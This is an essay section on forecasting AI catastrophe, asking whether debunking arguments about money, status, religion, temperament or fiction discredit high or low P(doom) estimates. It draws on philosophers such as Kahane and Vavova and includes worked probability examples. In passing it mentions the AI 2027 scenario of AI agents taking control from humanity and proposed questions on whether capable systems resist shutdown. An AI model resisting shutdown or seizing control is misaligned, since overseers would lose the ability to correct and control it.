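Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls AI a forecasting anomaly. The best automated forecasters now match or beat top humans on ordinary questions about world events, but both have kept underestimating AI. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Some experts Alexander spoke to don't think there is an anomaly. If there is one, it matters for P(doom), because skill in forecasting elections and wars would not fully carry over to forecasting AI capabilities,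 let alone what very capable AI will do.

### Why foreseeing progress is not enough

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts of AI milestones can show skill, because milestones happen often enough for the forecasts to be scored, but they warn that the milestones may mean little. In 2024, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast because the question defined parity by performance in exams.

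A better record of predicting AI milestones would still leave most of P(doom) untested. Suppose Vera and Hugo both predicted the past five years of AI progress exactly. Vera thinks there is a 40% chance of catastrophe once AI surpasses people, and Hugo thinks there is a 1% chance. Their records are identical, so we can't use them to tell which of the two is right.

Amodei and Barnett both run companies that expect AI to take over much human work, but Amodei gives a 25% chance that things go very badly, while Barnett thinks AI will probably behave acceptably.

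Daniel Kokotajlo has one of the better records of forecasting AI progress. In August 2021 he published an essay about what 2026 would look like, and he later graded it in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He then led the writing of *AI 2027*, a scenario that ends with AI agents able to take control from humanity. Todd reports that AI has moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts. This is good evidence for the scenario's account of capabilities and revenue, but the part about AI agents taking control can't be tested yet because its date hasn't arrived.

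Forecasters who were wrong about AI progress should still revise any estimate that depended on it. A superforecaster might have given 0.38% for extinction by 2100 partly because she thought there was only a 20% chance of very advanced AI by then. If she now thinks the chance is 80%, she should raise her estimate about fourfold, to 1.5%. That is half the specialists' 3%, and she has no reason to go higher unless her mistake about the pace of AI also makes her doubt her view of what such AI would do.

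Many of the tournament's questions about AI that resolve in 2030 also concern progress and its economic effects. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists, which the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the specialists 9%. A track record more relevant to catastrophe would have to come from questions about whether capable systems resist attempts to shut them down and what governments do after the first serious accidents.

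## Whether explaining a belief discredits it

Nobody can yet score a P(doom) for 2100, so critics often explain why someone holds a number instead of showing that it is wrong. They say that an executive warns of extinction to raise money, or that a researcher stays calm because his salary depends on it. A debunking argument goes one step further and concludes that the belief is unjustified because of what caused it. It runs:

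1. Some process X caused the person's belief.
2. X would have produced the belief whether or not it was true.
3. So X gives the belief no support, and a person with no other support for it should give it up.

In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011), the philosopher Kahane describes someone who decides what to believe by flipping a coin. Once she remembers how she formed the belief, she can't reasonably keep it.

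Most real cases are harder, because every belief has causes and many of them are irrelevant to whether it is true. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics, but that is no reason to doubt relativity. Someone has suggested that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease. Rejecting the ideas on that ground alone would be the genetic fallacy, which confuses the cause of a belief with the reasons for it. The disease may only have drawn Marx's attention to something he then found good reasons to believe. Kahane says a debunking argument works only if the irrelevant cause rules out such reasons.

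Some causes of a belief are also good reasons to hold it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen.

### What remains after a successful debunking

Suppose Tess started with a P(doom) of 5%. She gave an argument about how companies train AI a likelihood ratio of 4, which raised her estimate to 17%. She gave her friends' alarm a likelihood ratio of 2, which raised it to 30%. She then learns that her friends were all repeating one viral post, which would have frightened them whether or not it was right. She should remove the factor of 2 and return to 17%. She has no reason to drop to 5% or zero, because nobody has debunked the argument about training.

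Kahane calls debunking arguments "purely negative" because they can show that a person isn't justified in holding a belief, but not that the belief is false.

The reasons someone holds a belief matter more to people who rely on that person's opinion. Suppose an executive has a 90% chance of issuing a public warning if the danger is real and a 30% chance if it isn't, so the warning has a likelihood ratio of 3. If he stands to profit from the warning, the chances might be 95% and 80%, and the ratio falls to about 1.2. His warning is then almost no evidence of danger, but it isn't evidence of safety either. His motive also doesn't affect the quality of any arguments he gives.

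### When an influence is a reason for doubt

Upbringing, schools and friends influence almost everything people believe, so an irrelevant influence on a belief can't always be a reason to give it up. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, proposes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the disputed belief or the arguments for it.

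She imagines a volunteer who becomes convinced by some data that pet therapy helps elderly patients. The experimenters then tell the volunteer that they used hidden images to make half of the participants misread the data. The volunteer can't argue that because pet therapy works, she must be in the half who read the data correctly. If the data raised her confidence from 50% to 80%, and she now thinks there is an even chance that the images affected her, her confidence should drop to about 65%. The experimenters could also have been misled by hidden images, but they have no particular reason to think so and can keep their beliefs.

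General findings about bias apply to everybody, so they do little to discredit one camp. A critic needs evidence more like the experimenters' letter. Even then, the person has to know which way the influence pushed their belief, and Vavova notes that the right correction may be up, down or impossible to work out.

Her main example is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford graduates tended to accept a distinction about meaning that Harvard graduates tended to reject, although both groups knew the same arguments. Vavova thinks he should have become less sure of his view, because he considered the schools equally good. Someone whose P(doom) rose after a move to the San Francisco Bay Area is in a similar position, unless she has independent reason to think people there are better informed.

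White argues that cases like Cohen's are worrying only because intelligent people disagree. If so, debunking adds nothing to the problem of disagreement. Vavova answers that if a dictator had brainwashed everyone into the same opinion, nobody would disagree, but anyone who found out would still have reason to doubt it. Her answer is convincing, though in the AI debate debunking and disagreement nearly always occur together.

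### Money, attention and status

In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng says that people who warn of extinction can persuade governments to burden their competitors, impress investors, attract attention, present themselves as saviours or sell help with new regulations. Dossier's *AI Doomers Don't Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It*, a hostile newsletter article, adds that such warnings can help hype a stock offering. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the danger a story that the AI industry has imposed.

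The motive to raise money works regardless of the truth, because a false warning can raise money as easily as a true one. The claim that money caused the belief is weaker. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, reports that over half of the 1,580 researchers in the 2024 AI Impacts survey gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and most of them were academics without company ties. Amodei was discussing the risk with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity.

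Alexander is not neutral, since he helped write *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, but dates and forfeited money are easy to check. They show that people reach high estimates without a financial motive, and that Amodei's worry came before his company, though not that the warnings are right. Money could still make an executive repeat a sincere belief more often or more loudly. An executive who is exaggerating doesn't hold the belief he states, so the exaggeration discredits only his testimony. Even the Dossier article accepts that most of the people it attacks are sincere.

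Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues instead that talk of apocalypse or redemption distracts from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. She could be right even if the chance of extinction were 20%.

Ng also describes people who began with mild warnings, became more alarmist after receiving praise, and then kept going because they wanted to seem consistent. Audiences reward alarm whether or not it is accurate, so estimates formed this way wouldn't track the actual risk. But Ng names nobody and doesn't say how many such people there are. This process should push estimates up and rarely down, yet none of the concerned participants in FRI's adversarial collaboration raised theirs. They weren't performing for an audience, however, so Ng's account may fit public commentators better.

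Concern for status has also discouraged high estimates. *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, a guide by the campaign group PauseAI, quotes the AI researcher Jeff Clune as saying that admitting worry was once "almost dangerous from a career perspective". A desire to impress fellow academics is therefore a poor explanation for why some people spoke up early, though a high estimate may have earned them respect on LessWrong.

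Ng doesn't conclude that explaining a belief discredits it. He writes that any particular person's motives are hard to guess and that arguments about substance matter most.

### Religion, temperament and science fiction

Kahn's *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All* treats Elon Musk's prediction that money won't matter in 2036 as a sermon about the end times rather than an economic forecast. Gilman's *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (2026) similarly frames his interview with Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, in religious terms. Kelly says he believes in neither heaven nor hell.

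The resemblance between a belief and a religious idea doesn't show what caused the belief. The philosopher Schliesser (2026), in *Existential Risks in an Age of Science*, accepts that Christian ideas about the end of the world have resurfaced in secular form among environmentalists and longtermists, who give great weight to humanity's distant future. But he points out that fears based on science are much older than these movements. The Stoics of ancient Greece and Rome thought the solar system was unstable and that worlds ended again and again. After Newton, leading mathematicians worked on the question of the solar system's stability for much of the eighteenth century. Many people who worked on nuclear weapons also expected an apocalypse, and the danger was real.

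Supporting the charge would require evidence that AI specialists brought up with end-times beliefs give higher estimates than their colleagues, but the evidence that such beliefs affect how people see global risks comes from the general public. The reasoning that attributes predictions of doom to a longing for the end times would also attribute predictions of abundance to a longing for paradise, and Kahn's main example is a prediction of abundance.

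A forum post called *Paranoia, Cognitive Biases, and Catastrophic Thought Patterns* links extreme fear of AI to paranoid personality disorder, obsessive-compulsive disorder, generalised anxiety and psychosis. Anxiety can raise estimates of danger whether or not the danger exists, so it would be an off-track cause. But the post has no data on specialists, and the surveys of temperament among the public found only small correlations. The post also infers the disorder partly from the belief, then uses the disorder to explain the belief. It accepts that fear of nuclear war was rational, though anxious people presumably felt that fear too.

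Ng says that scenarios of AI takeover owe more to science fiction than to science. Many researchers may well have first met the idea in fiction, but, like Marx's skin disease, fiction would at most have drawn their attention to a question. The physicist Leo Szilard read H. G. Wells's novel about atomic bombs in 1932 and conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, but whether the reaction would work depended on physics. PauseAI says that fiction can also make people worry too little, because the hero usually outwits the machine.

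### The same test on low estimates

Commercial interest would make people play down a danger whether or not it was real. Alexander mentions that LeCun, the best-known sceptic among AI's pioneers, runs a $3 billion AI company. But LeCun was dismissing fears of an AI takeover years before he founded it. The argument from timing that defends Amodei against the charge of inventing a danger for profit therefore also applies to LeCun, but only partly, because he was working for Meta when he dismissed those fears.

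The evidence about pride is better because some of it is first-hand. PauseAI quotes Bengio as saying he didn't want to think too much about the danger of his own work, and Gowers admitted a similar reluctance. But both men had avoided the question, so their accounts are weak evidence about sceptics who examined the arguments and estimated 0.1%.

PauseAI goes further and suggests that critics call AI safety a cult or a corporate conspiracy because those explanations are comforting. It offers no evidence about any particular critic, so this is no better than calling worried researchers paranoid. It also says that the correct explanation for the warnings is that AI is dangerous. Under Vavova's rule, PauseAI can't use that claim to judge who is thinking clearly, because whether AI is dangerous is the question in dispute.

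The charges against low estimates therefore have the same strengths and weaknesses as those against high ones. Most of the suspected influences would affect people's estimates whether or not those estimates were accurate, but there is little evidence that they produced the estimates of specific people.

### Whether the two sets of charges cancel

Kahane warns that debunking can apply to both sides of a dispute, and that debunkers should first check whether a similar influence shaped their own belief. Even if both sides' debunking arguments succeeded, that wouldn't by itself justify settling on a number in the middle, because each argument removes support from only one estimate, and the remaining support for each can still differ.

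Hal also started at 5%. Arguments from the record of earlier technologies halved his odds, bringing him to 2.6%. His colleagues at an AI company were calm, and this cut his odds by a further factor of five, to about 0.5%. He then realises that they would be calm whether or not AI was dangerous, because their jobs depend on it, and he returns to 2.6%. Tess has meanwhile gone from 30% to 17%. Debunking has reduced the ratio between their estimates from nearly 60 to less than 7. The rest of the gap comes from arguments that nobody has debunked, and Hal and Tess can settle it only by examining those arguments.

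How much confidence each person should give up depends on how much of their estimate other people can check. Anyone can multiply Carlsmith's six credences and get 5%, regardless of who paid him, or count the technologies that have not caused human extinction. Kahane observes that the origins of a belief matter most when people have no further reasons to give and rely on intuition. In a P(doom), this happens when someone decides that training has a 60% chance of removing power-seeking, or that steam engines are a better comparison for AI than extinct mammals. Nobody can check those judgements directly, so a motive or mood behind them deserves more suspicion.

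Both camps depend on such judgements, so debunking doesn't favour either one in general. It most weakens estimates taken entirely from other people, because those who hold them have no argument of their own to support them.

### A check for any number

A reader can run the same test on their own estimate, whether it is 0.01% or 90%.

1. Write down the number with its event and date, then the reasons for it. Leave out who else believes it and how it feels.
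2. List what might have pushed the number regardless of the truth, such as a job, a group of friends, a frightening week or a dislike of someone on the other side. For each, look for a sign that it affected you in particular. One sign would be that the number moved when you changed jobs or friends but heard no new argument.
3. Remove whatever fails, and work out the number again from your starting point and the remaining reasons. If the result is very different, use the new number.
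4. Mark the steps that rest on intuition and try other values that a sensible opponent might choose. If the total swings from 1% to 40%, as Carlsmith's did, give the range as well as the number.
5. Imagine that someone with the opposite estimate excused their own influences in the way you have excused yours. If you wouldn't accept the excuse from them, don't accept it from yourself.

At the second step, you will often find that an influence may have mattered but you can't tell how much. Yarandi, in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls these gray cases. The discovery is worrying but doesn't justify giving up the belief. It is a reason to investigate further, for instance by asking someone with different friends and a different employer to go through the steps you marked as intuition.
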